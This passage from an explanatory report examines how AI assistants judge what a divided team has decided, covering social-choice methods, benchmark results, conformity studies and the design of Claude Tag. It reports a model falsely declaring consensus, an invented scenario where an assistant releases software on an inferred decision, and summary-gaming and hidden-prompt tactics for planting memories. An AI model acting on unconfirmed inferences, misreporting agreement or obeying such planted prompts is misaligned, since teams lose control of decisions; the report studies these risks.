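If the members disagree, the assistant could report several statements and leave the disagreement visible. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a group proportionally. In a list of *k* statements for *n* people, any *n/k* people who share a view are entitled to have it taken into account. The researchers prove that their method guarantees this if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts everyone's preferences perfectly, then test how close a real model comes.

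Researchers summarised the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy in five statements. They then assigned one statement to each person in a new sample of 100, and 84 said theirs represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to allow for a model's mistakes and to limit the total length. They would give nine tenths of the text to a view held by nine people out of ten, since giving the opposite view equal space would make the two look equally common.

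Two statements would probably be enough for Ana's team: that Ana and Ben want to ship on Friday, and that Chloe, Dev and Ed would rather not ship the full version then. These would make better notes than "the team decided on Friday". Giving each statement space in proportion to its number of supporters could be a mistake, though, if the minority's statement contains the news about the bug. Even with a fair list of views, an assistant would still need a way to decide what to do.

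### Following the team's rule or weighing welfare

An assistant that must choose one option could use the team's own decision rule, or estimate how well each option serves the members and pick the best.

The main reason to defer to the group's rule is that the assistant is trying to infer what the group intends. On List and Pettit's account, and on Ekins's, a decision belongs to the group partly because the group's procedure produced it. If the team has agreed that Ana sets release dates and she has chosen Friday, the team has decided on Friday, even if the reduced version would make more people happy. Following the rule also requires less guesswork. The assistant needs to know how the team decides and what it decided, and members can easily correct mistakes about either. It would be much harder for them to check an estimate of how much Friday matters to Chloe.

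An assistant can't always defer to the team's rule. The team may not have one, or its members may disagree about what it is, and voting on a rule would itself require a rule. A rule can also be unfair. If the same two people lose every vote and so work every weekend, an assistant that only follows the rule will keep helping the others outvote them.

Weighing members' welfare could reveal this. Suppose Ana, Ben and Ed each prefer R to D by one point, while Chloe and Dev would each lose six points under R because they would have to work through the weekend. The majority chooses R by 3–2, although R leaves the team nine points worse off in total than D would. A majority vote can't reflect that loss because it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

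But the assistant would need a source for the points. Tessler and colleagues explain that the Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because comparing the strength of different people's preferences is questionable, and because people could gain by exaggerating. Estimating the points from the conversation would add another problem, because Ana said far more than anyone else about what she wanted.

The two approaches work better together if the assistant uses welfare to suggest options and the team's rule to choose among them. In the Friday case, R is a good suggestion because it wins under several of the rules above and no part of the team is large enough to veto it. The assistant could easily miss R because Ed mentioned it only once and nobody responded. Even a suggestion has some influence, since people tend to discuss the options in front of them. The assistant should therefore present R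 as its own idea for a compromise, not as what the team wants. If the rule is that Ana decides, she can still reject R.

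## How well do current models judge what a divided group wants?

Nobody has measured this directly. The closest tests give a model several users who disagree, tell it how to settle the disagreement, and check whether it follows that instruction. Other studies look for specific errors that could lead a model to mistake a few members' views for the whole group's, but most of them use quiz questions, written opinions or simulated discussions instead of real meetings.

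### Following a rule that someone supplies

Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 and later revised, tests 26 models in invented office scenarios with simulated users. It uses the weighted formula from the first section, which multiplies each user's priority by how well an action serves them. Yang and colleagues set the priorities, the ratings of how well each action serves each user, and the list of permitted actions before testing begins.

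| Task | Scenarios | What the model does | What the designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | 304 for choosing requests, 1,298 for carrying them out | Decides whose requests to accept, then fulfils them | Each user's authority, with the higher level winning any conflict |
| Access to information | 216 | Shares a restricted resource with some users and refuses others | The list of authorised users |
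| Scheduling | 216 | Finds a meeting time by talking to everyone | Equal priorities, but the time must suit all required attendees |

In one scenario, a chief executive wants to halt development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and blog about it. The model being tested is told that the chief executive has more authority, so it only has to apply the rule. In the Friday meeting example, the equivalent would be telling the assistant that Ana outranks everyone, which makes Friday the correct answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score on Muses-Bench without inferring what a group intends.

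The table shows the four models with the best averages and one older model. The first column contains F1 scores and the others contain percentages.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping information from unauthorised users | Giving it to authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
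| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

Scheduling was the hardest task, and even the best model failed at it in a fifth of cases. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked private information, but about 40% of the time it also failed to give authorised users what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked more as conversations went on, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. That would be a problem for an assistant that privately asked Chloe what she meant by "fine" and then kept talking to Ana, because it might reveal Chloe's answer.

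Newer models did not always do better. On choosing requests, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 96.9. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 and GLM-5.3 from 94.2 to 91.2. But conflict may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues also tested four earlier models on the same conflict scenarios, but with only one top-authority user's request at a time. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the stronger models, the conflict scenarios may have contained harder instructions.

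The result was clearer in a similar check on scheduling, which kept the same participants and constraints but had one organiser use everyone's calendars to speak for the group. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of separate people.

Job titles can also mislead a model. In one test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models to ignore titles. Three models followed the stated authority as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. If Ana's team had agreed that Dev sets release dates, a model with this tendency might still follow Ana because she is the lead.

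In the transcript with the most relevant failure, Llama-3-70B suggests Wednesday at 10:30, and Rupert, a required attendee, says he can only do 11:00 or 14:00 because of critical system maintenance. The model replies, "It seems we have a consensus on Wednesday 10:30!", and tells Rupert that the time works for him too. This is close to Ana's "so we're agreed", except that Rupert had been much clearer than Chloe. It is a single example from a weak model, but Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B often committed to a time before asking about missing availability.

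Some tests involve several people but don't measure how well a model serves a group. In Li and Shi (2026), *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, an agent represents one person, such as someone selling a car, against another who wants information or concessions. Nine of the 13 models tested mostly protected the person they represented while still following legitimate requests. An assistant that represented only Ana and treated the others as opponents could do well on such a test and still be useless to the team.

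### Simulated groups agree too easily

Researchers often use simulated people because real teams are expensive to study. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether simulated groups agree as often as human ones. For each of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle online, Shao created a matching group of AI agents. Each agent started with the answer that one of the real participants had given before the discussion.

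Of the 45 human groups in which every person had posted something, 51.1% ended with everyone giving the same answer. The matching AI groups did so 85.2% of the time in a model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. These rates stayed just as high when Shao made every group talk for a fixed number of rounds, so stopping the discussion early wasn't the cause.

The AI groups' agreement also wasn't a reliable sign that they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's well-known letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the reasoning groups agreed, but 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

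An assistant could try to predict what Ana's team would settle on by simulating a discussion among its five members. Shao's results suggest that the simulation would often reach a consensus that the real team wouldn't. But those results cover only one puzzle, and unlike that puzzle, a question about a release date has no logically correct answer.

Simulated users can also lower benchmark scores. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play the users in Muses-Bench, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points because GPT-4o-mini was worse at following its negotiating instructions. The scheduling scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would succeed with real colleagues.

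### Repetition, confidence and numbers

People tend to mistake a repeated opinion for a popular one, and language models make a similar mistake with facts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and asked each model which fact in each pair was correct.

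The models usually preferred a government source to a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how many percentage points the models' preferences moved, compared with showing one user's version once.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's version, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, each with their own copy | 33.9 |
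| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media version. In the third, they still preferred the government version. Repeating the text therefore had far more effect than adding a second supporter. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

Listing each option once, with its supporters' names, would remove the repetition. But the last row suggests that a model might then give too little weight to the number of names, so it may be safer to count them with ordinary software.

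*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examines the effect of a majority's size and confidence. In the study, 23 open-weight models answered questions alone, then again after being told what other models had said. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the others' wrong one.

| What the others said | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
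|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave it, but one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave it, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four gave it with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four gave it with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models conformed more when there were more voices, but less when those voices sounded certain. If this carries over to meetings, Ben's support for Ana would mislead an assistant more than her confident tone would. Chloe's objection would help if the assistant noticed it, because a single dissenter reduced conformity in all three columns.

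The models conformed most on the subjects they knew least about. That is a bad sign for judging a team, because a model can't use general knowledge to work out what Dev wants. But the questions had correct answers and the other opinions came from AI models, so the percentages don't apply directly to a team of people.

Making models more stubborn can also make them worse at correcting their mistakes. The best previously published method helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general-knowledge answers, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correct answer from the others after getting a question wrong. Similarly, an instruction to distrust majorities would probably make an assistant doubt genuine majorities too.

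An earlier study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), also found that majority size usually matters, though not for every model. Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. Qwen2-72B, however, conformed more often when the majority shrank from six to five.

Naming who stated each fact can distort a model's decision, even when the names are accurate. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave models notes from scripted discussions among four AI agents. Each note began with labels for the agents who had stated that fact. In each of the 480 tasks, a model had to choose among three options, such as suppliers of a hospital scanner.

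In the version most like a hidden profile, only one agent mentioned each fact supporting the best option, while every agent mentioned the facts favouring a worse one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. Two smaller models also improved by 13 to 14 points when the labels were removed. But when the useful facts were widely shared, removing the labels made one of those smaller models less accurate.

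This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that adding a second name had little effect. The number of sources may explain the difference, since Imel and colleagues compared facts from one agent with facts from all four. Either way, an assistant should treat names differently for preferences and facts. It needs names to count how many people prefer a delay, but the fact that only Chloe mentioned the bug doesn't make it less serious.

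These four studies all use artificial exchanges about questions with correct answers. No published study seems to have tested whether models treat repetition, confidence or the number of speakers as signs of support when they read transcripts of real meetings.

### Minority views in summaries

The evidence that summaries lose minority views comes mostly from large public consultations. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions, and the sets varied in size. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it.

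The researchers trained a smaller model on these ratings to act as a judge, then used it to compare 18 summarisers. They found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions.

The finding is plausible but depends on an imperfect judge. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model compared on the same test reached only about 0.20, so anyone who asks one language model to check whether another has treated Chloe fairly may also get an unreliable answer.

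Summarizing a five-person meeting could be easier than summarizing a consultation, because a model can easily fit five views into a page of notes, while 300 opinions force it to leave things out. But it could also be harder, because people in a consultation write down their whole opinion, while Ed's view was one remark that nobody answered. A human annotator wrote the AMI summary that left out D's objection about losing the remote control, so people can make this mistake too.

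A smaller piece of evidence comes from recorded meetings. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that summarises what each person says, with examples from the AMI recordings. When several people discussed the same topic, the model sometimes wrote summaries too general to show the differences between speakers. For Ana's team, "discussed the timing of the release" would accurately summarise four people's remarks without showing who objected. No study appears to have measured how often summaries of real team meetings omit a minority view.

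### Crediting the wrong person

The evidence is stronger for speaker attribution, or identifying who said what, because researchers have tested it on real recordings. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty speech models with multiple-choice questions about 887 clips from meetings, lectures, broadcasts and everyday conversations. The clips averaged about 93 seconds and four speakers. One type of question gave the model a remark and asked which of five others came from the same person.

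For the reasoning questions, the researchers also made a second version of each clip, using voice cloning to put one remark in another speaker's voice. This changed the correct answer but not the words, so a model that guesses the speaker from the words will get at least one version wrong.

| Model | Correct on the original clip | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% |
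| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| A2R, which the researchers trained on voice-swapped clips | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by half, so the model probably relied partly on what each person was likely to say. This works well as long as people say what is expected of them. Suppose Ben, who had backed Friday all along, said quietly that he was worried about the tests. A model could attribute this to Chloe because she had been objecting. The notes would then miss that Ben had begun to share her doubts.

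Short remarks are especially likely to be attributed to the wrong person. The speaker-correction study found that speech recognition software sometimes merged one person's brief remark into someone else's longer one, even when the brief remark contained the important point. Ed's "could live with" might be transcribed as part of a longer remark by Ana and look like a concession from her.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions, points out that language models can correct some of these errors when they write summaries. They can do this from context, but context also leads them to attribute Ben's doubt to Chloe.

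Even if an assistant hears everyone correctly, it may later lose track of who said what. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested software that stores long conversations so that a model can look things up. They generated workplace chats in which colleagues disagreed, used different terms and sometimes reversed decisions. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system scored above 27.1%.

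Ordinary keyword search scored 43.2%, beating four of the five specialised memory systems. Most errors happened because the software failed to retrieve the right message rather than because the model misunderstood it. The researchers trace this partly to memory systems being designed for one user. Such systems may overwrite an old statement when a new one contradicts it. If Ana says "Friday" and Chloe then says "not Friday", the system could record that one person changed her mind.

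The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a competent search-based system had failed to answer. The scores show that the problem exists, but not how often an assistant in a real channel would answer incorrectly.

### A test nobody has run

No benchmark yet compares what an assistant infers from a real meeting with what the members privately report. Kim and Shah's study of the AMI meetings came fairly close, but it predicted whether members understood the decisions in the same way, not whether they accepted them.

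Such a test would need real teams making decisions that they later have to carry out:

1. **Before the meeting,** each member privately ranks the options.
2. **Straight afterwards,** each member privately reports what the group decided, how it decided, whether they accept the result, and whether they kept an objection to themselves.
3. **The assistant,** which sees only the transcript, estimates the probability that the group settled on each option or on nothing. It also estimates the probability that each member accepts the apparent result.
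4. **A week or two later,** the researchers check what the team actually did.

The researchers could score the estimates for individual members with a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (estimated probability − actual answer)²

The actual answer is 1 if the member accepts the result and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Ed privately accept Friday, although Ed likes it least, and that Chloe and Dev don't.

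| Assistant's estimates for Ana, Ben, Ed, Chloe and Dev | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for everyone, because Ana said they agreed | 0.36 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 95%, 95%, 60%, 40% and 50% | 0.12 |

The confident assistant does worse than one that knows nothing. The third does much better, even though it is completely unsure about Dev.

The group's intention is harder to score, because the members may report different decisions. If two say the team chose Friday and three say it chose nothing, the correct answer is that the members don't agree on what they decided. Researchers should also decide beforehand how to count silent people. About a fifth of participants in Shao's human groups never posted, and the share of groups in full agreement ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how he counted unspoken and unsubmitted answers.

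Edited transcripts could test for specific errors. The assistant's estimate of the group's support for Friday should barely change if Ana repeats her case for it three more times, but should rise if Dev says he supports it too. Swapping the names on two remarks would show whether the estimate depends on who is speaking.

Tests should also compare the assistant with simple methods, such as counting words or trusting the leader's last statement, and with people who read the same transcript. Team members could also try to predict each other's answers. If Ben, who has worked with Dev for years, can't tell that Dev objects, the transcript may not contain enough information for anyone to know.

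The private reports would be imperfect evidence, since people may still hold back or change their minds between the meeting and the questionnaire. Ranking the options beforehand could also change the meeting, since someone who has just written down that Friday is a bad idea may be more willing to say so. The researchers could check for this effect by having a random half of the teams skip the ranking.

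## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on what it inferred?

An assistant that acts on a wrong estimate of what a team wants can change what the team does before anybody has checked the estimate. The same estimate does little harm while it sits in a file that somebody may correct. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, is a useful case because it works with real tools and Anthropic has documented how it takes direction. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls it "multiplayer": everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and anyone there can pick up a task where somebody else left off.

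### Whose word Claude Tag follows

Someone usually starts a task by tagging Claude in a message, and Claude works in a thread under that message. According to Anthropic, anyone in the channel can then redirect the work by replying in the thread, without tagging Claude again. In the company's example, Jordan asks what is still open before a launch, and four minutes later Sam tells Claude to include some vendor quotes, which it does.

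Sam's request adds to Jordan's without conflicting with it. Anthropic's explanation of steering gives no rule for replies that do conflict. Suppose Ana asks for the Friday release, Chloe changes the request to the reduced version, and Ben changes it back just before Claude finishes. Ben may get his way because he wrote last.

A commenter raised this worry on launch day, in a discussion that adocomplete posted on the technology forum Hacker News, and feared that a co-worker could derail a task with "a worse idea". Someone writing as one of the developers replied that they tell Claude who started a conversation, and that when people disagree, Claude "patiently waits for a resolution". Waiting would be a good safeguard, but the reply included no test results. Waiting also wouldn't help with Dev, since Claude can't wait for people to resolve a disagreement that nobody has expressed.

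Claude Tag works differently when a task uses someone's own accounts, such as Ben's calendar. Anthropic says it designed Claude to take direction only from the person who requested the task and to treat other people's messages as information, so that person's instructions prevail over later messages from anyone else. Neither arrangement requires Claude to work out what the group has settled on.

Claude also keeps notes for each channel. Anthropic says Claude saves some facts on its own, including "decisions the channel made", and that any member can read the notes and have Claude change them.

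At launch, Claude could already reply to some messages without being tagged, but a simple classifier looked at each message separately. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced on 13 August that Claude reads messages together and can start longer work on its own. In its example, Priya has a theory about a bug and Devon has the evidence. Neither asks for help, but Claude opens a thread and starts investigating. Anthropic says Claude is now roughly 30% better at judging when to respond. The criteria it lists are how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. They don't include whether the team agrees that the work should happen.

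| Documented rule | How it helps | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the channel can redirect a task | Dev can change the plan in one line, without interrupting Ana | The last person to reply gets their way |
| Any member can correct the channel's memory | Chloe can remove "everyone agreed to Friday" | Ana can have Claude save it again |
| Claude can start work without a tag | Claude does useful work that nobody had time for | Claude starts on a plan that people still dispute |
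| Claude's access doesn't depend on who asks | Nobody has to go through Ana | Claude can do as much for Ben as for Ana, even if only she may set release dates |

Members can limit the third risk. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, anyone in a channel can tell Claude to respond only when tagged, and this then applies to everyone's threads. Another member could presumably reverse it just as easily.

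### Acting on a tentative lean

An assistant closes a question too early when it acts on a group's leaning as if it were a decision. Llama-3-70B made a smaller mistake of this kind when it wrote that the group had agreed on a meeting time that Rupert had just ruled out.

Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* warns of a similar problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If someone asks Claude to "babysit" a pull request until it merges, Claude may merge it as soon as the approvals arrive, while reviewers' comments are still open. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to merge only when the approvals are in, the comments are resolved and the person who asked has given a final go-ahead. It gives similar advice for design reviews, with the instruction "Done means approved, not just commented on".

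This works well for code because an approval is a distinct event that software can check. Ana's meeting had no such event. The advice also leaves the definition of "done" to whoever writes the task. If Ana writes "done when the new version is live on Friday", Claude could meet that condition without resolving anyone's objection.

### Notes that make themselves true

People who aren't sure what their group decided tend to check the notes. If the notes include "Decision: ship on Friday", members may come to believe it and act on it, which then makes the notes look correct.

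Rowe (2026), in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, describes learning that whoever takes and shares the notes controls the story of a meeting. The notes become the reference for what the group decided and who has to do what. Rowe thinks AI has automated this old source of power and made it harder to see. Rowe argues from personal experience, but the argument fits the earlier evidence that people can leave a meeting with different ideas of what they decided.

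Claude Tag could quickly start basing its answers on its own mistaken inferences. In its instructions for a channel that handles requests, Anthropic says that answers draw on "what the channel has already settled", meaning the channel's memory and past threads. If a mistaken inference were recorded there, Claude Tag would treat it as settled when answering later requests.

Researchers at Pluto Security tested part of this mechanism by having Claude save a harmless invented fact in one public channel. Claude repeated it word for word to a different user in another channel, and later brought it up when answering a question that hadn't mentioned it. Anthropic's current documentation describes separate notes for each channel and for the whole workspace, so a fact like this may not spread as far now. The researchers also used a planted fact, and didn't examine whether a misread decision would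 change what colleagues believed.

The loop can mislead the assistant as well. Suppose it thinks the team is equally likely to have settled on Friday or not to have settled on anything, and then Dev packages the release. If he would do this 80% of the time in a team that had settled on Friday and 10% of the time in a team that hadn't settled, the odds that the team settled on Friday become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if Dev has read the assistant's note, he might package the release 70% of the time even in an unsettled team. The odds are then only 8 to 7, a probability of 53%. If the assistant ignores its own influence on Dev, it will be far too confident that the team settled on Friday.

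Members can correct the notes, but Anthropic says checking them is the only way to know what Claude kept. It also says a correction in a thread fixes only that thread unless someone asks Claude to update its memory. So Chloe could correct Claude on Wednesday and see the same "decision" in a new thread on Thursday. Linking each note to the original remarks would make such mistakes easier to spot.

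### One member's wish in the team's name

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to tell the sales department about the Friday release, and it writes "the team has decided to ship on Friday". The sales department now thinks all five team members support the plan, when only Ben and Ana do.

Claude Tag has a partial safeguard. When someone in a thread asks Claude to post in another channel, Claude adds a line with a link to the thread and the name of whoever last addressed it there, so readers can trace the message to a person. But if Ben asks for the announcement and Ed then asks Claude to fix a typo, the line could name Ed as the person Claude sent it for, even though Ed prefers the reduced version.

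Another difficulty is that some members may have authority that others lack. Anthropic says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". This makes Claude predictable and gives Ana no more technical control than Dev. But if the group has a rule that Ana sets release dates, Claude's access doesn't reflect it, so members would have to write that rule into the channel's instructions.

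Chen and colleagues report agents that misjudged who had authority, either by following the less senior of two people or by accepting superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was in charge. Some of the studies they reviewed tested a remedy that ties each instruction to a record of the person's role and permissions. This helps only if someone has written down who has authority, and Ana's team never did.

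### Plans that changed somewhere else

A group can change its mind in a corridor, on the phone or in private messages. Anthropic warns that Claude in a channel has no access to anything people say only aloud or in direct messages. Even in Slack, if someone tags Claude partway through a long thread, it gets only some of the messages.

Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes a thread of more than 15 messages in which colleagues disagreed, a little tensely, about what sales material they needed. Without first trying to settle the question, Hema Thanki, a product marketer, asked Claude to write what the original requester wanted. She later noticed that Claude had worked from only part of the thread, which had skewed the framing, and pasted in the rest. The document took four versions and about 45 minutes. The mistake did little damage because Claude had only written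 a draft and Thanki knew the discussion well enough to catch it.

Taking something back can also be harder than people expect. If Chloe deletes her "fine" from a thread that Claude has already read, Claude isn't notified and keeps the original, so she has to withdraw it in a new reply. If Claude announces the release in another channel and Ed objects underneath, the session that posted the announcement doesn't receive his reply.

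A recurring task can keep running after the group no longer wants it. Pluto Security's researchers set up a daily task with one sentence from one member, and Claude didn't ask anyone to approve it. Such tasks continue even if their creator leaves the organisation, although any member of the channel can change or stop them. Anthropic suggests having Claude review its notes every week and remove entries that no longer apply. That would catch an old project name, but it might miss a plan that the team abandoned in person the day before.

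### Speaking for the notes

People who know that software is writing the record may start talking to the software. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarization optimization, by analogy with the tricks that websites use to rank higher in search results. Someone who wants their view in the summary might:

- use phrases that match its headings, such as "key takeaway" or "action item"
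- speak early, or when the meeting moves to a new topic
- make short, clear statements and repeat them
- contrast the favoured point with another, as in "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun"

Evron and Schneier cite research in which models gave too much weight to the start and end of a transcript and couldn't reliably tell instructions from ordinary content. They don't describe a meeting where anyone successfully exploited these weaknesses, so their article is better read as a prediction. The prediction is plausible, because repetition strongly influenced models in the tests with conflicting facts.

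The evidence that companies manipulate assistants outside meetings is firmer. *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Microsoft report on websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some of the buttons contained hidden instructions for the visitor's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found over 50 different such prompts from 31 companies. If a channel's assistant has a lasting memory, a member who wants to shape later decisions has a similar reason to get a sentence into that memory.

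Rowe replies to Schneier that people have always influenced the minutes, so organisations should govern this behaviour instead of hoping to stop it. Rowe has a point, and intent may not matter much. Ana could say "So we're agreed" without thinking about the software, and a summariser could easily pick up the phrase.

Evron and Schneier expect colleagues to disapprove of obvious gaming and organisations to audit meetings for it. The technical defences they mention include giving repeated content less weight and showing readers where each claim came from, both of which would help Chloe. They also suggest weighting remarks by the speaker's role, which could make things worse when the team lead already does most of the talking.

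### Private doubts in the wrong hands

An assistant that asks people privately what they think could also leak their answers. In a small team, removing names may not hide who said what. If the assistant tells Ana that three members of her five-person team have doubts about Friday, and she knows that Ben, like her, has none, she can work out who the three are.

Leaks are the best-documented harm from AI in meetings. The law firm Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) mentions a US court case about an AI note-taker that recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after a participant had left. OECD's *AI Meeting Assistants Leak Confidential Business Conversations* (2024), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, says that Otter.ai and Zoom's AI Companion shared what people said after meetings, causing a potential deal to collapse. The AI Incident Database's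 *Incident 811* lists similar alleged leaks by the same two products, so the two entries may not be independent. Fortune (2026) reported that the adviser Arielle Patrick told a conference she had often seen clients lose legal privilege, the right to keep lawyers' advice confidential, because a note-taker sent notes to a group without a lawyer on it.

In all of these cases, the software passed on what people had actually said. None involves an assistant carrying out a decision the group hadn't made. That kind of failure could easily go unreported, because a team would probably blame it on a misunderstanding between colleagues.

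Claude Tag keeps notes from one-to-one messages separate from a channel's notes, so an answer Chloe gives privately should stay out of the channel's memory. When Claude uses someone's own accounts for a channel task, that person can ask to review every result before Claude posts it. An automatic check for sensitive content is also available, but Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee".

Fear of exposure can do damage even when nothing leaks. Chen and colleagues describe people sharing an AI account who left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because others might look. Dev might be as guarded with the team's assistant.

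### Who answers for the result

Suppose Ana starts work on a release, Ben redirects it, and Claude relies on a note it wrote itself. If the release goes badly, all three will have contributed without any of them clearly making the decision. Chen and colleagues point out that an action can combine one person's request with other people's messages, stored memory and several tools, and that a task can appear to succeed even though an approval was invalid.

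In the connected tools, actions appear under Claude's own account. Claude Tag gives administrators a log of who requested each task, so the log would name Ana, although Ben may have given the instruction that led to the action.

*Multiplayer Tool Calling*, from the workplace messaging company Mattermost, distinguishes up to four roles each time an agent uses a tool in a channel, including the initiator, who triggered the request. Administrators can also set approval rules for each tool. This makes it clearer who did what, but somebody still has to record why the agent believed the team wanted the action. For a release, that would mean keeping the request, every later change and the note the agent relied on.

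### Which of these failures researchers have tried to fix

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 instances in which an assistant built around one user created a risk by involving other people. They sorted these instances into five domains.

| Risk domain | Instances | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Information crossing from one person to another | 52 | An assistant reveals something private to a whole group at once |
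| Authority and control of resources | 21 | An invalid approval leads to a booking |
| Mistakes about who is speaking and when to reply | 20 | An assistant answers a remark meant for a colleague |
| Coordination of shared tasks | 17 | A group's travel plan leaves out one person's preferences |
| Social disruption | 8 | Parents inspect their children's conversations with an assistant |

Only 32 of the 118 instances had a remedy that somebody had built or tested. For another 70, the researchers only proposed one, and 16 had no response.

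Two of the gaps matter most for a divided team. Chen and colleagues found no proven way to carry several people's preferences and agreed limits through to a final plan that is both workable and fair. The only coordination remedy anyone had implemented retrieves missing information from other participants, which could help an assistant discover Chloe's bug but not decide what to do about it. Chen and colleagues also found no proven way to stop an invalid approval or false evidence from leading to a consequential action.

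The counts partly reflect what researchers find interesting or easy to test, and privacy accounts for 44% of the total. The review also didn't search court cases or industry reports systematically, so it may miss some of what happens in ordinary offices.

### From "so we're agreed" to a release

In this invented continuation of the Friday meeting, the team has an assistant that takes notes and works in the team's channel. An administrator has connected the assistant to the release system.

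| When | What happens | What goes wrong | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, end of the meeting | Ana says "so we're agreed", and the assistant notes "Decision: ship the new version on Friday" | Premature closure | A note with Chloe's condition and Dev's silence |
| Tuesday afternoon | The assistant saves the decision to the channel's memory | The note becomes the record | A link from the entry to what each person said |
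| Wednesday | Ben has the assistant tell the company that "the team" will ship on Friday | Borrowed authority | "Ana and Ben plan to ship on Friday" |
| Thursday morning | Chloe and Ed agree in private messages that the reduced version is safer, and Ed says so under the announcement | Stale intent, because neither message reaches the assistant's task | An objection in the thread where the assistant is working |
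| Thursday afternoon | Dev asks what the team decided, the assistant says "Friday", and he packages the release | The record confirms itself | An answer that mentions the doubts |
| Friday morning | Ben writes "tests are green", and the assistant connects this to its note and releases the new version | It acts on an inference | A release system that requires a named person's approval |

Several of these steps use features that Anthropic documents, including saved decisions, replies that don't reach the original session, and work that nobody requested. The last step is the least likely as most teams would set up Claude Tag, because Claude Tag usually opens a draft pull request for code and leaves a person to merge it. Nobody in the story lies or tries to manipulate the notes, and the assistant reads everything it can see.

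Ana may be satisfied with the result if she has the final say on releases. But if the team needed everyone's consent, the assistant has released a version that three of the five members ranked last. When Chloe complains on Friday afternoon, Ana can point to the note, the announcement and the package Dev prepared, and ask why Chloe didn't say anything sooner.

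## When should the assistant act, ask, or help the group decide?

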